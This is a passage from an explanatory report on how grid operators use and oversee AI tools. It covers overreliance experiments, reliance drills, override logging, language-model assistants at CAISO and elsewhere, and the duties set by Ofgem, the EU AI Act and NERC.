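Other surveys have focused on where AI could help and how much companies want it. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) drew on 110 experts to show where machine learning could improve grid tools. It concluded that system operators need to change how they do research if they want to progress faster while still testing carefully. Largue (2025), in *Utilities get the message about innovation and AI shows survey*, reports that 96% of 166 utility leaders regarded AI as a strategic focus. Their enthusiasm was greater than the confidence NERC's respondents reported, but it is not evidence that control-room staff would catch an error.

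### What experiments have found

The most relevant study with grid operators took place at TenneT, which runs high-voltage networks in the Netherlands and Germany. Its GridOptions tool forecasts possible line overloads up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to reconfigure substations. Staff see several options, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues argue that this design reduces both overreliance and underreliance on the tool.

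In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 steps in the control room. Nobody failed a step, though some needed help, and the average score for task success was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI was lower, at 69. Three of the operators then used the tool freely on a few broader tasks and rated its usability at 92 and its workload at zero.

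These are good results for a new tool, but Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that no test included a poor solution from the AI. The tests therefore showed that operators could use GridOptions, but not whether they would notice when it was wrong. The researchers, two of whom work for TenneT, also note that a more stressful situation might have produced different results. At times the operators skipped the last step, a drawing that shows which switches to change, because they already knew the answer. This saves time when the tool is right, but a test with a wrong switch in the drawing would show whether it is safe.

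*Beyond Recommendations* did include a situation where the AI's preferred option was a bad one. Its participants were airline pilots, who also make important decisions under time pressure. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), groups of eight pilots had to choose an airport for a diverted flight. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which the airline also preferred. But Hanover was running out of capacity, and pilots learned this only if they thought to consider traffic. The researchers counted a pilot as overreliant if they chose Hanover without doing so:

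| Support | Overreliant pilots |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| AI recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Two other AI designs | 4 of 8 and 3 of 8 |

Overreliance was six times as common with recommendations in this sample. The increase was statistically significant, but the estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 39 times. The results for the other two designs could easily be due to chance. Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations. The others had a sensible-looking answer and did not ask about traffic, which the AI had left out.

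In an earlier scenario, the AI favoured Casablanca, and almost every pilot without AI also chose Casablanca. Agreeing with the AI therefore doesn't prove that someone relied on it. To distinguish agreement from reliance, a grid operator has to look at cases where the AI is wrong, and if those are rare, someone has to create them.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes reliance drills, in which managers deliberately impair the AI's output and watch whether staff notice. In the paper's military example, operators could find the mistakes by comparing the AI's conclusions with other data. If many people miss the same kind of mistake, managers can change the procedure, for example by adding a checklist.

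A grid operator should test staff with planted errors in a simulator, where a missed error cannot cut off anyone's supply. Suppose the operator plants 40 errors among 400 recommendations over a few months, and staff catch 26. Their detection rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of 50–78%. The operator should also measure how often staff reject the 360 correct recommendations, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors.

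A simulator also lets a grid operator separate the effect of AI from that of other improvements made at the same time. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) did this in a simulated chemical plant with four groups of 23 people. One group worked without a tidied alarm list, while another had AI support as well as other aids. Most participants were engineering students, which makes the experiment cheaper but a weaker guide to how experienced operators behave.

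### Turning overrides into monitoring data

Every time staff change or reject an AI output, they produce evidence about the AI and about their own judgement. A useful record looks like this:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Model version 14, at 15:00: demand of 9,300 MW at 18:00 |
| Decision | Forecaster raised it to 9,600 MW at 15:04 |
| Reason | Snow has closed schools early, so more people will be at home |
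| Outcome | Demand was 9,550 MW, so the error fell from 250 MW to 50 MW |

Staff can choose a reason from a short list in seconds and add details after the shift. The record should include approvals as well as overrides, because staff who rely too much on the AI approve recommendations they should have rejected. If staff reject an action rather than a forecast, engineers have to estimate what the action would have done by re-running the situation in a simulator.

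The average effect of overrides can be misleading. Suppose the region's forecasters changed the evening peak forecast on 60 days last year:

| Days | Number of overrides | Model's average error (MW) | Average error after the override (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 100 | 130 |
| Extreme weather | 10 | 450 | 250 |
| All | 60 | 158 | 150 |

Overall, the overrides helped slightly. They improved forecasts for extreme weather by 200 MW on average but made ordinary forecasts worse by 30 MW, perhaps because forecasters reacted to noise. A manager who noticed only that most overrides did harm might ban them, which would leave an average error of 450 MW on extreme days, more than the 400 MW that the region holds in reserve for forecast error. If forecasters had made only the ten extreme-weather overrides, the average error over the 60 days would have been 125 MW.

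To apply this finding, the region has to define extreme days in advance, for example as days when the forecast temperature is outside the model's training data. Staff also need to examine days without an override. If nobody stepped in on four other extreme days with an average error of 500 MW, a list of overrides would leave out those missed opportunities.

If managers use forecasters' scores to blame them for bad overrides but not for bad approvals, the safest course for a forecaster is to approve everything. The scores are more useful for deciding when people should intervene and what they need to practise.

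Some researchers measure reliance more directly by recording a person's judgement both before and after they see the AI's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies this to people who watch for cyberattacks on drones. Two of its measures separate useful reliance on the AI from useful reliance on oneself:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

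$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{times the person kept the right answer}}{\text{times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

Suppose engineers in the invented region write down their own choice in 200 simulated cases before they see the AI's. Both are right in 130 cases and both are wrong in 20. Only the AI is right in another 30, and the engineers switch to its answer in 24 of those, which gives a RAIR of 80%. Only the engineers are right in the last 20, and they keep their answer in 8 of those, which gives an RSR of 40%.

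If engineers never change an answer that the AI shares, they end up right in 162 cases, compared with 150 for the engineers alone and 160 for the AI alone. Together they are barely better than the AI alone, although at least one of them had the right answer in 180 cases. In most of the cases they missed, the engineers gave up a correct judgement. An explanation that persuades engineers to accept more of the AI's advice would raise the RAIR but might lower the RSR further, so operators should test how explanations affect both.

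Trust questionnaires cannot replace these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of AI-assisted decisions, classifies trust as a subjective measure and lists RAIR and RSR among the objective ones. TenneT's trust score of 69 could come from operators who check the tool carefully or from operators who simply dislike it.

### Language-model assistants and agents

Control rooms are starting to use language models, which answer questions in ordinary text, and agents, which also run other software to complete a task in several steps. Most of this work is on tasks whose results a person can check before they affect the grid.

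CAISO uses a tool called Genie to review requests to take lines and power stations out of service, usually for maintenance. The details in these requests feed into market and reliability studies, so a wrong entry can cause problems later. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explain in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that Genie looks for anomalies and compares each request with similar past ones. It retrieves relevant documents before it answers and cites them, to reduce the risk of invented facts. It also suggests next steps, but operators make the final decision.

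In July 2025 CAISO was still testing the agents in its AI outage management tool one at a time, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The developers had created artificial test cases, and CAISO had chosen review time as its first measure of success but was still working out how long reviews took without AI. A year later the tool was in daily use, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, who works for OATI, the company that built it. Each night the tool analyses over 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, or about one a second. Staff had previously spent about 40 hours reviewing some 700 daily requests, or three to four minutes on each.

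Time is a risky main measure because a reviewer who approves everything unread will be the fastest. Khuhro gives no figure for how many problems the tool misses. At an industry conference, the panel that included CAISO and OATI took a question about missed events. They recommended comparing AI outputs with established methods and testing each use and each area separately, and described human reviewers as a second line of defence.

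That defence works only if reviewers look at requests the AI has passed. Suppose the AI flags 60 of 500 requests a day, and two of the other 440 contain an error. Reviewers who read only the flagged requests will find neither. Reading a random tenth of the rest as well takes about two and a half hours a day and finds around six missed errors a month, which is enough to estimate that the AI misses about 60 a month.

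Other assistants answer questions about operating procedures. Parran, in *Building Trust in LLMs*, describes one meant to preserve the knowledge of experienced operators who leave. It has to base its answers on trusted documents and handle the same question worded differently. New staff may learn faster with such a tool, or they may never learn the procedures because they can always ask. Utility leaders quoted in T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* want repeatable results as well as transparency. Staff can test both by asking each question in ten different ways, comparing the answers and checking that the cited passages support them, since an answer can cite a real source and still be wrong.

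eGridGPT is a more ambitious research platform from the US laboratory NREL. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, explore how it could combine several AI agents with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. They call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight before the industry relies on generative AI. Later slides from the same laboratory, NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), apply principles from high-risk industries, including a reluctance to oversimplify complex situations. That is a demanding standard for a tool whose main attraction is that it condenses a lot of information into a short answer.

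A simulation can catch some mistakes before a person sees them. At the same conference, a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models invent types of data that do not exist and sometimes ignore instructions. The laboratory's design has agents use conventional power-flow software and then re-run the safety analysis with the recommended action included. The second analysis can show that an action would overload a line. It won't help if the agent gave the simulator an out-of-date model of the network, so staff also need to see which data the agent used.

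Several newer projects are at an early stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a first step towards agents that turn an engineer's request into simulations and summarise the results, with a record of what they did. These are planning studies, not live control. AINETUS, an open-source assistant whose partners include TenneT and the French grid operator RTE, uses a simulator to train and test its agents, according to LF Energy. It grew out of the EU project AI4REALNET, which has a test plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios and uses software that imitates cyberattacks and equipment failures, according to CORDIS. The plan also covers workload and trust, so it could show whether an assistant still helps when staff are busy and some of its inputs are false.

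### Is a person's approval more than a formality?

Operators can know things that never reached the model, such as an early school closure or a phone call from a crew. Requiring an operator's approval also provides a clear chance to stop a bad action and makes one person answerable for the decision. Operators often have time to consider a suggestion properly. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) notes that operators anticipate most overloaded lines and deal with them in advance. Its assistant suggests several actions in under three seconds, shows their likely effects and waits for the operator to choose one. If the line will not overload for another hour, the operator has nearly all of that hour to decide.

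The case against having an engineer approve every instruction is that there are too many and they come too fast. The invented region's 12 large batteries receive a total of 3,456 instructions a day, which would leave one person 25 seconds for each, even with no breaks or other duties. Almost all the instructions would be correct, and Cassiadoro and colleagues warn that monotonous work leaves people less mentally active and more likely to make errors. Approval under these conditions can be worse than none, because the engineer takes the blame for decisions that nobody could have assessed, and managers may leave out other safeguards because they believe a person is checking. ERCOT expects AI recommendations to make operators' decisions both faster and better informed, but an operator who uses all the saved time to decide sooner has no more time to judge each recommendation.

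The two sides disagree mainly about whether staff have enough time to use their judgement, which a reliance drill can measure. Suppose the region's staff catch 32 of 40 planted errors when they have ten minutes for each case, but only 4 of 40 when they have 25 seconds. Their approval would then be a real safeguard for tomorrow's maintenance plan but almost none for battery instructions. For the batteries, staff would do more good by approving the day's plan and the automatic limits in advance, reviewing a sample of instructions afterwards and keeping the ability to stop the fleet. A person should approve decisions that cut off customers whenever the grid can safely wait, and the control room should have enough staff on shift to give that person the ten minutes.

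## What do regulators require, and for how long?

Regulators in Britain and North America mostly judge a company by its results, such as a stable supply or fair treatment of customers, and let it choose its own tools. The European Union has also written rules specifically for AI, but they cover only some of the AI used in grids.

Some rules are binding, while others are guidance, which a company can depart from if it has a good reason. Rules also differ in whom they apply to. The provider is the firm that develops and supplies an AI system, and the user may be a system operator, a network company or a battery owner. An operator that builds its own demand forecast is both provider and user.

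| Rule | Force | Provider's duties | User's duties | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British licence conditions | Binding, with fines | None, except through its contract with the user | Meet every condition, with or without AI | As long as the user holds the licence |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | Good practice | Explain how the system can fail and how to recognise wrong results | Assess risks, monitor and review regularly | From concept to decommissioning |
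| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Binding once these duties apply | Monitor performance, report serious incidents | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, keep logs | The system's lifetime; at least six months for logs |
| NERC reliability standards | Binding, with penalties | None directly | Keep the grid within set limits and follow set procedures | As long as the user runs that part of the grid |

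### British licences and Ofgem's guidance

Ofgem licenses companies that generate, transmit, distribute or supply electricity. Some licence conditions specify exactly what a company must do. Others set a principle, such as treating customers fairly, and leave the company to work out how to comply. Ofgem considers this framework already suitable for AI, so its May 2026 guidance adds good practice rather than new duties. If the guidance conflicts with the law or a licence, the law or licence prevails.

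Ofgem does not accept AI as an excuse for breaking the binding rules, and a company can't outsource its responsibility to a supplier. Suppose the invented region is in Britain, and a supplier's update makes the outage detector miss most rural faults for three months. If Ofgem investigates whether customers were treated fairly, the network company is responsible for the missed faults. The company might recover some of its losses from the supplier, but only if their contract puts that risk on the supplier. Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, so a company with a turnover of £500 million could be fined up to £50 million.

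Under competition law, if AI fixes prices or passes sensitive price information between competitors, Ofgem can ask a court to disqualify directors for up to 15 years, and IT managers can be held personally responsible. Ofgem therefore expects companies to keep records showing that they checked their AI for such effects. This matters most for battery dispatch, where several optimisers could learn to keep prices high without anyone programming them to.

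The guidance covers AI from concept to decommissioning. Ofgem expects both the AI and its surroundings to change over that time. Besides drift in the data, it lists ageing equipment, signals that arrive at different intervals after a system change, and staff who come to trust the AI more or less than they did at first. Ofgem suggests that companies could detect such changes with an independent system, such as a second AI of a different design, a simulated copy of the grid or conventional software. The invented region's fallback forecast, which runs every day in shadow, would be one example. Because this is a suggestion, a company that monitors drift in some other way has not gone against the guidance.

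Ofgem also wants companies to review their arrangements regularly and in proportion to the risk, but lets them set the dates and thresholds. A yearly review might be enough for a tool that summarises maintenance reports but far too rare for one that controls 600 MW of batteries. This flexibility makes the guidance usable for very different systems, but it also makes it hard to show that a company has monitored too little, unless the results are bad enough to break a licence condition.

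Data protection law also creates a problem for long-term monitoring. Ofgem warns that no practical, reliable method exists for removing data from a trained model. If a household has a legal right to have its meter readings erased, the company may have to delete the model and train a new one without them. Old versions kept for rollback would contain the same readings. Companies can avoid much of this by training on totals for a whole street or substation, when the task allows.

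### What counts as enough evidence?

Ofgem has started to ask how companies can prove that their AI works, which it calls AI assurance. It draws evidence partly from its AI Reg Lab, which has met every four months since October 2025 to discuss regulatory questions about new uses of AI. The February 2026 session concerned a tool for equipment records. The needs Ofgem recorded included confidence levels, information on uncertainty, and evidence that the tool works on different kinds of equipment even when data is incomplete. Another concern was that confidential data might leak between customers of the same cloud service.

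Ofgem has also proposed a technical sandbox, a controlled environment where companies could try out AI before using it on the live system.

In June 2026 Ofgem asked the industry for evidence on AI assurance before and after deployment. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) lists "limited approaches to real-time monitoring of AI system performance" among the possible challenges raised in early conversations. Ofgem does not report how many companies it spoke to or what monitoring they had, so this point needs investigation before it can be treated as a finding. Another possible challenge on the list, which may be more fundamental, is that companies have no shared understanding of how much evidence is enough to show that an AI system produces good outcomes.

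A regulator would learn much less from an outage detector's overall accuracy than from its detection rate in rural areas or the share of its alarms that are real. Ofgem suggests many kinds of evidence, including stress tests, decision logs, independent audits and monitoring in use, but requires none of them. It also wants assurance to cover how the AI works with the rest of the grid, because a good model can still cause harm if its output reaches the wrong control system.

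The call for evidence closed on 12 August and created no new requirements. Ofgem has since proposed good practice guidance on assurance and is seeking feedback in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. If the guidance goes ahead, it should give companies a clearer idea of what evidence to collect, but it would not by itself require them to collect it.

### Lucy Yu's review and the government's response

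The government's AI Champion for Clean Energy goes further and proposes changing how the grid is run. Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks* is an independent review published in September 2026 under the title *The Grid We Need Now*. It makes recommendations in four areas: risk-based operation and planning, benefits for consumers, governance for increasing autonomy, and faster use of AI that already works. Xinhua reports that Yu wants risk-based operation by 2035, risk-based planning by 2036, and a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network.

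Under a fixed rule, the invented region holds 800 MW of reserve every hour in case its largest power station fails. If it switched to risk-based operation, it would continually estimate the likelihood and harm of a failure, and hold less reserve when the risk is lower and more when it is higher. This could save money without making the grid less reliable, but only if the estimates are right, and they are difficult to check.

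Suppose a model puts the chance of the station failing at one in 5,000 each hour, which means an average of 1.75 failures a year. If the true risk is twice as high, the average is 3.5. Three failures in a year would be unremarkable in either case, so staff might need several years of records to discover that the model's estimate is only half the true risk. Pooling the records of similar stations would let them find out sooner. A national testing centre could help pool them if operators shared their failures with it as well as their successes.

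The governance recommendations matter because nobody has settled how to decide when an AI system should be given more autonomy. The government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* suggests introducing AI in stages, with shadow running and a gradual transfer of responsibility. Each stage needs a test for moving to the next, and a good record may be weaker evidence than it seems. If engineers approve 1,000 battery instructions and none would have broken a limit, the true rate of bad instructions could still be as high as about 0.3%. The invented region's batteries receive 3,456 instructions a day, so at that rate they would receive about ten bad ones a day once the engineers stopped checking.

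Ministers have welcomed the review but have not yet committed to its recommendations. In *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*, McCluskey called the review "exciting stuff". The government plans to respond mainly through an AI for Clean Energy Strategy, which will consider any changes to funding, legislation or regulation. It expects to keep updating the strategy. Until 6 November 2026, the government was also collecting views on assurance for the whole system rather than each AI application.

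Whole-system assurance is needed because companies will adopt AI at different speeds. A firm that controls thousands of home batteries might use advanced AI while the local network company still relies on conventional tools. The firm could change power flows on the network in ways the network company cannot fully observe, even though the network company is still responsible for keeping the lines within their limits. Testing each company's software separately would not reveal this problem.

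### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI. In electricity, this means AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of supply. The Act requires monitoring of these systems for as long as they are in use, and divides the work between provider and user.

Suppose a network company in the EU buys an AI system that detects live fallen wires and cuts their power. The provider must design the system to record events automatically throughout its life. Under the AI Act's article on post-market monitoring, the provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. It must keep the technical documents for ten years after putting the system on the market. The network company must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign trained people to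 oversee it. Where the company controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose. If the company has reason to think the system has become dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

The provider relies heavily on users' reports to monitor its system. A detector's logs contain the alarms it raised, but evidence of a wire it missed may exist only in the network company's repair records. A contract should therefore require the company to share confirmed misses, with enough detail for the provider to find the cause.

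Users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is too short for much of the monitoring that grids need. A company that deleted its logs after six months could not compare this January with last January, and might lose the record of a winter storm before the next winter. Companies can keep logs for longer if data protection law permits it.

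A provider must normally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, within ten days if someone died, and within two days if it caused a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It is unclear how that phrase applies to a power cut, since a blackout may be very serious but end after four hours. Such a blackout could still be reportable if it damaged people's health or property. The duty to monitor also matters, because a detector whose recall falls slowly from 95% to 80% may never cause an event that anyone recognises as an incident.

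Retraining can also move duties from one company to another. A user that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties for the modified version, including assessing again whether the system complies. Changes that the provider planned and assessed from the start do not count as substantial modifications. A company that intends to retrain a detector every month on its own data should therefore have the provider include that process in the original assessment.

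These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply. The EU then amended the Act in 2026, so companies should take the date and wording from the current consolidated text rather than an older guide.

### Which of the four uses are high-risk?

Most AI in grid operation is probably not a safety component. The Act defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A non-binding introductory passage that helps interpret the Act narrows this for critical infrastructure to components that directly protect equipment or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function.

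| Use | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | A forecast that planners use to schedule plants and set reserve | A forecast that automatically triggers disconnections to prevent an overload |
| Balancing | Software that looks for the cheapest plants to call on | AI that disconnects a line before it overheats |
| Outage detection | A tool that tells crews where to look for a fault | AI that finds a live fallen wire and cuts its power |
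| Battery dispatch | An optimiser that decides when to buy and sell | AI that detects overheating and shuts the battery down |

This is one interpretation of the text, and courts or official guidelines could interpret it differently. The demand forecast is the hardest case to classify. A forecast that is far too low during a cold spell could contribute to power cuts that endanger people, so it seems to fit the definition. But a forecast does not directly protect anything, and operators could hardly run a grid without one, so the introductory passage suggests that it falls outside the definition. The second interpretation seems stronger for an ordinary forecast, because planners and reserves can keep its errors from causing harm.

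A sensible safety design can also take a system outside the high-risk rules. Suppose a battery has an AI optimiser and a separate program that checks every instruction against fixed limits. The program performs the safety function, but it probably does not count as AI under the Act because it only follows rules that people wrote. The optimiser counts as AI, but it may not be a safety component because the checking program prevents the danger. The battery's owner might then have no high-risk duties for either. That is reasonable for fire and overload, but it leaves out harm that the limits do not prevent, such as a battery that is repeatedly empty when the grid needs it.

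The Act is also weaker on unequal performance. It requires some users of high-risk AI to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using it, but exempts critical infrastructure. A network company's reason to compare rural and urban detection rates would have to come from other laws or its own policy.

### North American rules apply to results

Most North American reliability standards do not mention AI. NERC's balancing standard, BAL-001, limits the mismatch between supply and demand in each area, and the limit tightens as grid frequency moves further from normal. An area may not exceed the limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. The same limit applies whichever forecasting method the operator uses.

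Such a rule can't go out of date when the technology changes, but it can reveal a failing model only after the operator has used up its other protection. Suppose a forecast in the invented region is 600 MW too low, and staff cover the gap with reserve within 20 minutes. The region has complied with the standard. It would still comply if this happened every evening for a month, although it would pay for a great deal of reserve and have little left for a power station failure.

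Another NERC standard, TOP-010, comes closer to requiring transmission operators to monitor software. They must have a process for dealing with poor-quality data and analysis in the real-time assessments they use to judge whether the grid is secure. They must also have a separate monitor that warns staff if the alarm software stops working. An AI tool that formed part of these assessments would presumably fall under the standard, while a day-ahead demand forecast probably would not. The revised security standards that FERC approved in 2026 also affect AI, but they cover who can change a system rather than whether its output is accurate.

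Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), an analysis for US generating companies, leaves open whether an AI decision exposes a company to the same enforcement as a human one. Even unintentional violations can bring substantial penalties. When setting penalties, NERC considers whether the company reported the problem itself, cooperated with investigators and had a compliance programme, so good monitoring records could reduce a penalty even if they did not prevent the violation. If an AI bidding strategy leaves a plant unable to deliver during a shortage, the company may also face contract penalties and questions about market manipulation.

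State regulators, who oversee local utilities, have begun to ask more specific questions about AI. According to Mondaq, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations as of August 2026, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. It asked electricity, gas and water companies how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October. In September, New York ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, an audit in New York cited risk in a "growing dependency" on AI.

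Reporting twice a year will show regulators where utilities use AI, but it is too infrequent to catch most failures. A model retrained monthly could change six times between reports. The reports would be more useful if they included each model version's error against the same baseline, any switch to the fallback, and the reason for the switch.

NIST, the US standards institute, has published AI 800-4, a report on the difficulties of monitoring AI after deployment. Companies can use it to plan their monitoring, but NIST does not regulate utilities and the report creates no duties for them.

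### Should regulators demand specific evidence?

Some advisers to regulators want companies to produce particular kinds of evidence, while others worry that detailed rules would delay useful tools. Ofgem is also wary of prescriptive rules, arguing that they would have to account for every eventuality, which is very difficult when a technology develops as quickly as AI.

The retraining experiments support part of this argument, because their results varied between models and types of drift. A rule that every operator must retrain monthly would therefore have little evidence to support it. A rule setting one maximum forecast error would be no better, since an error of 3% might be poor for a whole country and excellent for a single street.

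Regulators can still set specific requirements if they specify the evidence and leave the method to the company. Frontier Economics took roughly this position in its response to Ofgem's call for evidence, when it proposed a record of who gains and who loses from each higher-impact system. A regulator could also require every operator to store its original forecasts, compare them with a baseline and report the errors for peak times. These requirements would not stop an operator from adopting a new model, and most of the evidence would be useful to the operator anyway.

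techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* also supports stronger evidence, although techUK represents technology companies, which would have to supply much of it. It calls for continuous monitoring instead of one-off assessments, and for criteria to identify the AI-supported decisions that need extra safeguards. It wants the government to map where critical infrastructure uses AI and who is responsible for it. To limit the burden, it would add AI to existing systems for reporting incidents rather than create new ones. That would work for a blackout, which operators already have to report. It would work less well for a slow loss of accuracy, unless the existing systems also covered near misses and long periods on the fallback.

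Most operators of critical infrastructure buy their AI, so techUK also proposes that suppliers reuse the same evidence for several customers. This would save money on questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as whether the supplier signs its updates. Each operator would still have to test a forecast's accuracy on its own grid, because the best forecasting method varies from one grid to another.

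The argument for independent audits is that companies can miss their own errors. The Hornsdale battery's setting and NESO's published skip rates were both wrong, and neither error required concealment. The main objections are cost, delay and a shortage of people who understand both AI and electricity grids. Even the EU AI Act lets providers of safety components for electricity supply assess their own compliance, without requiring an outside body to approve the components before use.

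An auditor who tests only the model will also struggle to keep up with retraining. If an operator retrains every month and the auditor visits once a year, the auditor examines one version in twelve. Auditing the monitoring would be more useful. The auditor could choose past dates at random and ask for the forecast, the inputs, the model version and the actual demand. The auditor could then add a 150 MW bias to a copy of the data and check whether this triggers the alarm. These checks would remain valid after the next retraining and would not require the regulator to decide which model is best.

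A lack of detailed rules can also slow adoption. In its *Vision*, the government warns that without clear expectations, companies may avoid AI even when the technology is ready. A company told only that its evidence must be "proportionate" may finish a trial and still not know whether it can use the tool. A specific requirement, such as a year of errors measured against a baseline, would let it start collecting that evidence on the first day of the trial.
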